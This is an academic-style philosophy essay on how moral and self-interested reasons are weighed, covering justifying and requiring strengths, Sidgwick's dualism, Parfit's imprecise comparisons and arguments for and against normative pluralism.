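Steps 3 and 6 contradict each other. Tucker replies that "the justifying strength of saving five" does not refer to the same thing throughout the argument. On his view, a reason for an option is a way it is better than a particular alternative. Saving five lives is better than getting a car because five people survive, but it is in no way better than saving the same five and one more. So there is no reason to save five rather than six, and nothing to weigh against the extra life.

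He gives each life a justifying strength of 100 and a requiring strength of 50, the car 300 and 30, and the upgrade 10 and 1.

| Choice | Strengths for the first | Strengths for the second | What you may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lives or six | 0 and 0 | 100 and 50 | save six |
| Car or upgraded car | 0 and 0 | 10 and 1 | take the upgrade |
| Five lives or upgraded car | 500 and 250 | 310 and 31 | either |
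| Six lives or car | 600 and 300 | 300 and 30 | either |
| Six lives or upgraded car | 600 and 300 | 310 and 31 | either |

If all four options are available, you may either save six lives or take the upgraded car, which seems right. With seven lives at stake, the requiring strength would be 350, and you would have to give up the car. Tucker could move this threshold by changing the figures, but his theory implies that there is one.

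His answer resolves the contradiction, but it has an awkward consequence when the people saved are different. Suppose you can save either Oscar or both Bert and Ernie. If Oscar's survival is a way in which saving him is better, the reason to save him has a justifying strength of 100, and the reasons to save the other two have a combined requiring strength of 2 × 50 = 100. You may then save one stranger and let two die, though you may not let three die to save one. Tucker acknowledges that his account is more permissive here than when the larger group includes the smaller. Many people will think it is too permissive, since they believe that we should save the greater number, other things being equal.

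Berker raises a more general objection. Gert and Tucker define the two strengths by how a reason helps to make acts permissible or required overall. Berker argues that a reason's weight can't be defined by such effects, even if the reason only pushes an act towards being permissible or required. He adds that rules for combining the two strengths lead to "wildly implausible" verdicts. This second objection may be more damaging. A theorist could answer the first by treating the two strengths as a hypothesis instead of defining them, but the hypothesis would then have to get cases right, and verdicts like the one about Oscar count against it. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) discusses Tucker's pairwise tournament as part of work on modelling discretionary decisions in artificial intelligence, though a model can be useful there without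 being the right account of reasons.

### Is something that only justifies a reason?

The customer's consent permits the tattooist to use her needle, but it doesn't seem to count in favour of using it, so it is odd to call his consent a reason for the tattoo. Daniel Muñoz and Nathaniel Baron-Schmitt have discussed whether a consideration has to favour an act, as well as justify it, to be a reason. Tucker thinks little depends on the word "reason", and would be equally happy to speak of weighing considerations.

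The difference between consent and the child's need does matter, however. On Gert's theory of rationality, both might have justifying strength and no requiring strength. But the child's need understandably attracts people to the rescue, whereas people don't tattoo a stranger just because he wouldn't object. So the two strengths leave out part of what the child's need contributes.

The same gap appears when we ask which permissible act is better. Muñoz ranks options by the requiring strength of the reasons for them. This works well for the moral version of the fire case, where saving the child has 100 and avoiding the burns only 5, so the rescue is better and therefore supererogatory. But for rationality, avoiding the burns has a requiring strength of 100 and saving the child has 0. Staying out would then be the more rational choice, although Gert wants the child's need to be a reason for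 going in. If we rank by justifying strength instead, the rescue ranks higher in rationality, by 1,000 to 100, but staying out ranks higher in morality, by 500 to 100.

Margaret Little and Coleen Macnamara propose that reasons can commend an act without demanding it, and Tucker accepts commending strength as a third measure. This measure would explain why Portmore ought to send his mother flowers when he is obliged only to send a card. The flowers have more to commend them, but no reason requires them. However, it adds another set of numbers that we can set only by consulting our judgements about which acts are better. The addition still seems worthwhile for anyone who believes in supererogation, because we can't tell from a theory of permission alone which permissible acts are admirable.

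### Other people's interests within rationality

If Gert and Tucker are right about the two strengths, it doesn't follow that morality and rationality are separate. Tucker assumes that the same scales can represent both. He thinks they can weigh pleasures and pains for utilitarianism and expected utilities for decision theory. Morality and rationality would still differ if the same reasons had different strengths in each. For example, if self-interest counted for more in rationality, spending your summer salary on a car might be permissible by one standard but not the other. Tucker takes no position on whether they do differ.

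The disagreement that matters for the thief is about whether altruistic reasons have requiring strength in rationality. Tucker's argument that they do is about morality. If you can carry two children out of the building as easily as one, you must save both, and only requiring strength could make it wrong to leave the second. To ask the same question about rationality, suppose that a man accepts the burns, picks up one child and leaves the other, though he could have carried both just as easily and safely. On Gert's account, leaving the second child is not irrational, because it exposes the man to no harm.

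Most people would find the man's behaviour baffling as well as wicked, and it is harder to explain than that of Suikkanen's bystander, who saves himself some effort. Gert could reply that we are baffled because we can't imagine a normal person doing this, and that a strange motive need not be irrational. But we would call the man irrational if he turned down a free upgrade to his own car for no reason, and it is hard to see why wasting a heated seat should be irrational when wasting a life is not. To be consistent, a defender of Gert has to say that the difference lies in whose loss it is, which is the point in dispute.

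Even if the owner's loss has a small requiring strength, only finders who gain very little, like the one who threw away the family photographs, would be acting irrationally. The thief gains a lot of cash, so he might still have done something that morality forbids but rationality permits, and he could still ask which of the two he ought to follow.

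## Is there a verdict above both morality and self-interest?

Suppose the thief morally ought to return the wallet but prudentially ought to keep it. He can still ask what he ought to do, without qualification. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick concluded that nobody could answer this question by reasoning, and regarded that as a failure of reason itself. Most later work on the subject starts from his argument in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874).

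### Sidgwick's two principles

Sidgwick accepted two theories of what people ought to do. Egoism requires each person to bring about as much happiness as she can for herself, while utilitarianism, or universal benevolence, requires her to bring about as much as she can for everyone. Suppose the thief would enjoy the cash and never suffer for taking it, but the owner would lose more happiness than the thief gained. Egoism then requires the thief to keep the cash, and utilitarianism requires him to return it.

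Hambly (2024) explains in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason* that each theory seemed reasonable to Sidgwick because of a fact about human beings. The first is that every person is a separate individual. Sidgwick wrote that "the distinction between any one individual and any other is real and fundamental". The quality of my own existence therefore concerns me in a way that other people's does not, and he did not see how anyone could prove that I was wrong to base my choices on this. The second is that every person is part of a larger whole. When I think of myself in this way, it seems reasonable to want what is best for the whole, and my own share has no special importance. Sidgwick took this idea so far that he denied it was self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to other people whose happiness depends equally on us.

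Sidgwick called the result the dualism of practical reason. *Sidgwick's Ethics* (2025) defines it as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality". Conflicting advice need not be a failure of reason, since one piece may be better than the other, but each of Sidgwick's theories covers every choice and is supposed to have the final say. If both are true, the thief ought to keep the money and ought to return it, and he has no stronger reason to do one than the other. *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008) adds that the conflict threatens Sidgwick's grounds for believing the theories. He took both principles to be self-evident, and two self-evident principles can't contradict each other. He thought only a just God could remove the conflict, by making sure people never lose by doing what is best for everyone. In the last edition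 of his book he still wrote of a "fundamental contradiction" he could not resolve.

Some philosophers, including Parfit, take Sidgwick to mean that people have sufficient reason to follow either theory. On that reading there is no contradiction, because the thief may follow whichever he likes. Hambly sides with scholars who reject this reading, which does make it hard to see why Sidgwick was so troubled. Hills (2009), in *The Significance of the Dualism of Practical Reason*, treats the dualism as a powerful argument for scepticism, because it implies that nobody can show that an egoist is rationally required to accept morality.

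The contradiction also disappears if egoism and utilitarianism each describe one kind of reason among others. Skorupski (2001) argues that practical reason, broadly understood, includes prudence among many principles that other principles can defeat. The thief's gain is then a reason to keep the money, and the owner's loss is a reason to return it. But we would still need to know which reason is stronger.

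Another response is to give up egoism. Roger Crisp defended something like Sidgwick's dualism in 2006, but in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (Crisp 2025) he doubts that self-interest is rational. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants are prepared to sacrifice value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants are entirely unselfish and give no weight to whose good is at stake. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group. He also thinks that doubts about the self threaten egoism more than utilitarianism. An egoist can accept that a person is only a connected series of experiences, since she can still try to make that series as good as possible. But Crisp has become more sympathetic to a Buddhist view, on which there are only moments of consciousness and no self that lasts through them. On that view, a world with more well-being can still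 be better, but it is harder to make sense of what is good *for* a particular person.

Crisp's planets example seems to show that people need not favour themselves. This counts against Sidgwick's egoist, who thinks they must, but it doesn't follow that people are forbidden to favour themselves, and the thief needs only permission. Crisp holds his new view tentatively, because he believes that philosophers should suspend judgement when equally well-informed colleagues disagree with them.

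### Parfit's imprecise comparisons

Parfit accepted that people have both kinds of reason, which he called partial and impartial, but he thought something could be said about their relative strength. He took Sidgwick to argue that we could compare them only from a third, neutral point of view, and that there isn't one. Parfit answered that we can compare them from our own actual point of view, so we don't need a neutral one.

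Hambly defends the answer with an example. You can give a benefit to either A or B. If both are strangers, you look for reasons that have nothing to do with who they are. If you are A, you find an additional reason to choose A, which is that you would benefit. Imagining the case in these two ways helps you notice reasons but doesn't create them, so you can ask how strong each one is without taking up a third point of view. This removes an obstacle to comparing the reasons, but it doesn't show that the comparison has an answer.

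Parfit thought that there is such a verdict, but an imprecise one. In *Conflicting Reasons* (2016), he holds that impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, but that we often have sufficient self-interested reasons to do what makes things go worse, and sometimes to act wrongly. In *Responses* (2017), he distinguishes imprecision from indeterminacy. Some normative questions are indeterminate and have no answer, but questions about the relative value of very different things often have answers that are only imprecise. His view resembles Chang's idea of parity.

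An imprecise comparison can still settle some cases. Suppose a stranger's interests count between a tenth as much and exactly as much as your own, and no more precise figure is correct. Suppose also that the money is worth 50 to the thief and 100 to the owner. Her loss then counts for between 10 and 100, and since his gain of 50 lies within that range, he has sufficient reason to keep the money or return it. If the money were worth only 5 to him, his gain would fall below the range, and he would have decisive reason to return it. Parfit's view doesn't tell us where the range begins and ends, and whether the thief has decisive reason to return the money depends on that.

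### Normative pluralism

Normative pluralists deny that there is a verdict above both morality and self-interest. Portmore illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You are playing chess and your king is in check. The rules of chess require you to move it one square to the left, which is the only way out. Etiquette requires you to resign, because your position is hopeless. Self-interest favours offering a draw, because your opponent hasn't noticed how badly you are doing. And you have promised to text your wife during the game, so morality requires you to break the rules and use your phone. According to pluralists, each of these four answers is true relative to its own standard, and there is no further answer about what you just plain ought to do.

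The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this pluralist view from nihilism, on which nothing matters. Pluralists believe that at least some of the standards have real authority, and deny only that any standard has the final authority to decide between the others.

Hambly distinguishes two kinds of pluralist. A conceptual pluralist thinks that the concept of ought simpliciter is confused or defective, so the thief's question makes no clear sense. A non-conceptual pluralist thinks that the question makes sense but that no act fits the concept, just as no number is the largest prime. A clear explanation of what the concept means is enough to refute the conceptual pluralist, but to refute the non-conceptual pluralist we also have to show that some act fits it.

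Portmore objects that pluralism doesn't fit the way people talk. When he searched the website of *The New York Times* in 2020, he got 820,437 results for "ought", one for "morally ought" and none for "prudentially ought". This is weak evidence, since people often leave out what the context makes obvious. A chess teacher, for example, doesn't add "according to the rules" to every sentence. Portmore's better example is a diabetic with dangerously low blood sugar. We wouldn't tell her that she ought to wait to eat until everyone has food, although etiquette requires it. We seem to think that waiting would be a mistake, and not only by the standard of health.

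### Copp's regress

The best-known argument for pluralism comes from Copp (1997), in *The Ring of Gyges*. In Plato's story, Gyges has a ring that makes him invisible, and he can use it to kill the king of Lydia and marry the queen. Copp assumes that morality forbids this and that self-interest requires it. If one of these overrides the other, Gyges ought simpliciter to follow that one. Brown (2023), in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, sets out Copp's argument that neither does:

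1. Suppose that a standard, S, settles conflicts between morality and self-interest. S must then have more authority than either.
2. The claim that S has more authority is itself normative, so it must be true according to some standard, R.
3. If R is S itself, then S has more authority only according to S. This is circular, and it can't show that S is special, since other standards rank themselves first too.
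4. If R is a different standard, it must have more authority than S in order to settle the matter. But then S is not supreme, and we need another standard to establish the authority of R, and so on without end.
5. So no standard is supreme.

Copp considers whether R, the standard by which S is superior, could have the same authority as S. He replies that some further standard would have to make them equal, unless each established the other's authority, which would still be circular. If R and S were incomparable, S would be superior only from the standpoint of R.

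Brown reports several replies. Owen McLeod points out that S is a standard for how to act and R is a standard for how to justify S, so R could rank above S as a standard of justification while S still guides action. This removes the contradiction in the fourth step but not the regress. David Killoren thinks the regress is harmless. McLeod also suggests that the authority of S might be a basic fact with no explanation. That would stop the regress, but Copp can reasonably ask why anyone should believe in such a fact.

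The argument's second step is probably its weakest. It assumes that authority is always authority according to some standard, which a defender of ought simpliciter denies. Copp's own account of morality makes this assumption look optional. He holds that moral standards are authoritative, roughly, when a society needs its members to accept them in order to flourish, so he explains their authority by a fact about what societies need, without appealing to a higher standard. His opponent can ask why the authority of S couldn't also rest on a fact. Copp could answer that a society's needs support morality and an individual's needs support self-interest, and that there is no third kind of need to rank them. This seriously challenges his opponent to find the right fact, but it doesn't prove that there can't be one.

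### How many standards are there?

Evan Tiffany, who defended pluralism in 2007, starts from the ways people justify what they do. They cite desires, projects, the law, social conventions and artistic norms as well as morality and prudence. Tiffany takes this variety at face value. He argues that there are moral, legal and prudential reasons, but that nothing counts in favour of an act without qualification.

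Brown objects that reasons can have many sources without being reasons in many senses. Suppose you have duties to your friends because of your friendship and a duty to help strangers that doesn't depend on any relationship. Nobody would infer that "reason" means one thing in the first case and another in the second, or that morality can never settle a conflict between the two duties.

On Tiffany's view, all standards are equal, each has authority from its own perspective, and we decide how to divide them up. This makes standards very easy to create. Portmore describes the many-books standard, which an act meets if it involves touching three or more books. Jogging fails to meet it, but joggers have no reason to care. Case argues in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False* that unrestricted pluralism, on which every coherent standard provides reasons, turns into either nihilism or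 subjectivism. For any act, someone could make up one standard that requires it and another that forbids it. If all standards count equally, the thief has no guidance. If only the standards he accepts count, he can choose them to suit his wishes.

Pluralists can avoid this by restricting the list of standards. Portmore replies that they must then explain why the list includes morality but not the many-books standard, without saying that we have unqualified reasons to comply with one and not the other. If they say that, they admit that some reasons don't belong to any standard.

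Mathea Sagdahl's book *Normative Pluralism* (2022) offers a way round the problem. She rejects the idea that reasons come from standards and starts with the reasons themselves, which are facts that genuinely count in favour of acts. These reasons fall into two sets, moral and prudential, and no reason in one set is stronger than, weaker than or equal to a reason in the other. Morality settles conflicts among moral reasons and prudence settles conflicts among prudential ones, but nothing settles a conflict between the two sets. Sagdahl concludes that the concept of ought simpliciter is "coherent but empty", which makes her a non-conceptual pluralist.

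She supports the division into two sets with Sidgwick's two ways of seeing oneself, as an individual and as part of a larger whole. But people also see themselves as members of a family or a nation, and she has to explain why these identities don't produce further sets of reasons. She tentatively relies on Brink's argument that each of us is essentially a rational agent and essentially a *particular* rational agent, so we face requirements of both kinds. Hambly finds this unconvincing. The prudential half of Brink's argument requires people to promote their own rational agency, which isn't the same as their own good. For example, a person in chronic pain might benefit from dying, although death would end her agency. The argument also derives reasons from what it is to be an agent, so the objections to Korsgaard apply to it too.

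### Two doors

The strongest objection to pluralism is that some conflicts between morality and self-interest seem to have an obvious answer. In a case from Crisp's earlier work, you have to go through one of two doors. If you choose door A, you will feel a minor twinge in your leg. If you choose door B, you will feel nothing, but a stranger out of sight will get an extremely painful electric shock. Prudence favours B and morality requires A. Most people would say that you ought to choose A, and they don't mean only that you morally ought to. A pluralist has to deny that there is any further fact about what you ought to do, and Sagdahl accepts that you have sufficient reason to choose either door.

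Sagdahl first replies that the conflict may not be real. A person who would shock a stranger to avoid a twinge has a vicious character, and people with such characters tend to have worse lives. If so, prudence also requires door A, and you ought to choose A in the sense that every standard requires it. Hambly notes that this depends on a demanding theory of what is good for people. If a good life consists of pleasure, or of getting what one wants, a callous person might be better off avoiding the twinge.

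Her other reply is that we shouldn't trust our reaction if the conflict is real. The person facing it would need to have no interest in love or respect, no feelings of guilt, no wish to be virtuous and almost no risk of punishment. We can hardly imagine being like that, and our outrage may distort our judgement. But the thief fits this description fairly well, and most of us still feel able to judge him. Hambly also points out that the reply may undermine Sagdahl's own verdict. If we can't trust the judgement that this person ought simpliciter to choose A, it is unclear why we should trust the judgement that he has sufficient reason to choose A.

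The objection also works in the other direction. Suppose you can hold a door open for a stranger or hurry to an operation that will save your sight. Morality surely permits you to hurry, so Sagdahl can say that you are justified in going because every standard permits it. But she can't say that missing the operation to hold the door would be a serious mistake, all things considered, only that it would be imprudent.

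Case has a related example in which nothing needs to outweigh anything. Suppose that you have £100, and that a sponsor has offered to make your donation for you if you attend a dinner:

| Option | Moral value | Value to you |
|---|---|---|
| Donate the £100 and stay at home | 10 | 0 |
| Spend the £100 on a different dinner | 0 | 10 |
| Attend the sponsor's dinner | 10 | 10 |

You obviously ought to attend the sponsor's dinner. But it is morally only as good as donating and prudentially only as good as the other dinner, so neither standard alone singles it out. Sagdahl replies that morality and prudence may be so entangled that the sponsor's dinner would be the best option by each standard alone, which again depends on her theory of prudence. She could say more simply that it is the only option acceptable by both standards. That is true, but it helps you to choose only if you ought to do what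 is acceptable by both, and an "ought" that takes account of both looks very much like ought simpliciter.

Case's example is easier than Two Doors to use against pluralism, but it proves less. The sponsor's dinner comes out best however much weight we give to moral and prudential reasons, as long as both get some. So the example suggests that the two kinds of reason bear on a single question, but not that we can compare their strengths.

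Hambly proposes that even if the two sets of reasons are not comparable, there may be something you ought simpliciter to do, which is *either* what morality requires *or* what prudence requires, though neither in particular. Similarly, a hungry donkey between two equal bales of hay ought to eat one of them, but there is no particular bale it ought to eat. On this view, a thief who keeps the cash from a wallet is not making a mistake, all things considered, but a thief who throws the wallet into the river is, because he satisfies neither morality nor his own interests. Sagdahl thinks that an ought simpliciter would have to settle conflicts between morality and prudence. Hambly answers that what matters is that you would be making a mistake if you didn't comply with it.

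This view is more plausible than Sagdahl's, but it has the same difficulty with Two Doors, since it implies that choosing the shock is no mistake. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has to accept that at least some moral reasons can be compared with some prudential ones and are stronger than them. Parfit's view is the most cautious one that allows this.

### One stock of reasons or separate domains?

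These disputes rest on a question about what "moral" means in the phrase "moral reason". Howard and Laskowski (2025), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, contrast two answers. On the subset view, there is a single set of reasons, and moral reasons are some of them, as red books are some of the books on a shelf. What you morally ought to do is whatever those moral reasons favour. On the domain view, morality and prudence are separate standpoints. Every reason could count from both, but with different weights.

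If the domain view is true, something has to decide between the domains. Defenders of ought simpliciter who accept this view appeal to a further, authoritative standpoint, which Howard and Laskowski compare to a supreme court that hears appeals from lower courts. Copp's regress threatens this kind of standard. The subset view doesn't require a further standpoint, because someone who wonders what to do, all things considered, simply weighs all the reasons together instead of only a selection of them.

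Brown defends a similar picture. On his account, what you ought morally to do is what would be the thing you ought simpliciter to do if only moral considerations were in play. He imagines a family dinner at which a relative makes a derogatory remark. You have a moral reason to object, but doing so would be awkward for you and upset the host. Pluralists describe this as a clash between standpoints, each of which commits you to a different act. Brown answers that the judgement that you ought morally to speak up doesn't commit you to doing so, because it leaves out your non-moral reasons. Only a judgement about what you ought simpliciter to do can commit you to an act. On his view, the conflict you feel is between reasons that belong to a single set.

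He also uses this role to explain "ought simpliciter" as the concept we use to settle what to do without choosing arbitrarily, an idea he takes from Tristram McPherson's *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*. This is a good answer to conceptual pluralists such as Derek Baker, who complains that phrases like "what you really ought to do" are hopelessly vague, but two doubts remain. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, consider whether several concepts might fit this role equally well and give conflicting results, in which case the thief's problem would arise again in choosing between those concepts. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that if claims about what we ought to do describe facts, then knowing those facts does not settle what to do. Brown could reply that someone who judges that she ought simpliciter to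 leave, and still wonders whether to leave, hasn't really made the judgement. But he admits that some philosophers reject such a close connection between judging and intending.

Neither the subset view nor Brown's account of the concept refutes Sagdahl, who also begins with a single kind of reason and sorts reasons of that kind into "moral" and "prudential". She adds only that reasons from different groups cannot be compared. So whether there is an overall verdict for the thief depends less on how we classify reasons than on whether we can weigh the owner's loss against the thief's gain.

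Defenders of the subset view have to explain why morality seems to have more authority than etiquette, and Baker argues that they can't. If rules of etiquette provide no reasons, we need to explain what they lack, and we can't just answer "authority", because that is what we were trying to understand. If they do provide reasons, those reasons seem to have the same standing as moral ones. Howard and Laskowski reply that reasons of etiquette are real but weak, just as a cent is currency but is worth less than a dollar. Some people feel that the two kinds of reason differ in more than weight, and Howard and Laskowski answer that a large difference of degree can have that effect. A Powerball jackpot and a win at the local bingo night are both sums of money, but only the jackpot changes the winner's life. They allow that a considerable reason of etiquette might outweigh a very weak moral one,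 which seems right, since most people would tell a host a trivial lie about the soup to be polite.

Baker's harder examples are conventions such as the Mafia's code of silence or the racial etiquette of the segregated American South. If every convention provides reasons, these do too. Howard and Laskowski answer that the code gives reasons only to gangsters who accept it, and that its immoral parts give weak reasons that moral reasons defeat. Many people would deny that the code gives a gangster even a weak reason to kill an informer. The subset view would be more plausible if conventions gave no reasons by themselves. For example, the only reason not to use the wrong fork at dinner could be that it may puzzle or offend somebody.

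### What a utility function takes for granted

Decision theorists represent a person's preferences with a single utility function, but this doesn't settle conflicts between morality and self-interest, because the function only records how the person has already weighed the two. In the earlier example, the money is worth 50 to the thief and 100 to the owner. If the thief gives her interests a fifth of the weight of his own, returning the wallet scores 20 and he keeps it. If he gives them four-fifths, returning it scores 80 and he returns it. His preferences are coherent either way. If he can't say whether he prefers one option or is indifferent, his preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function represents them.

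Copp compares the missing verdict with a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining individuals' rankings into one ranking for society meets certain reasonable conditions. Copp thinks that there is similarly no acceptable standard that combines the rankings of morality, self-interest and the rest. The chess game can illustrate the problem if we suppose that three of the standards rank your options like this:

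| Standard | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | text your wife | resign | offer a draw |
| Etiquette | resign | offer a draw | text your wife |
| Self-interest | offer a draw | text your wife | resign |

If you go by the majority of standards, texting beats resigning, resigning beats offering a draw, and offering a draw beats texting, so your preferences are circular, like Maurice's. You could avoid this by adding up how much better each option is by each standard, but that requires a common scale, and Parfit and the pluralists disagree about whether one exists. Copp does allow that if all the standards rank the options the same way, any overall ranking would have to match them.

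Decision theorists can represent Parfit's view with many utility functions, one for each permissible weight on a stranger's interests. Suppose that in Two Doors your twinge counts for 1 and the stranger's shock, before weighting, counts for 1,000. If a stranger's interests count at least a tenth as much as your own, the shock counts for at least 100, and every function ranks door A first. If Sagdahl is right that the reasons do not compare at all, we can't exclude a weight of 1/2,000. The shock then counts for only 0.5, less than the twinge, so door B is also permissible.

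Giving up a single utility function can also lose you money. Suppose that on Monday you follow morality and pay £50 to spare a stranger a painful shock. On Tuesday someone offers you £30 to let the shock go ahead, and you follow prudence and accept. The stranger gets the shock and you have lost £20. A person with one utility function would never make both choices, because if sparing the stranger is worth £50 to her, she won't give it up for £30. A pluralist can say that the two choices together are imprudent and have no moral merit. But by Tuesday the £50 is already gone, so prudence still favours taking the £30, and the pluralist has no overall verdict that you should refuse it.
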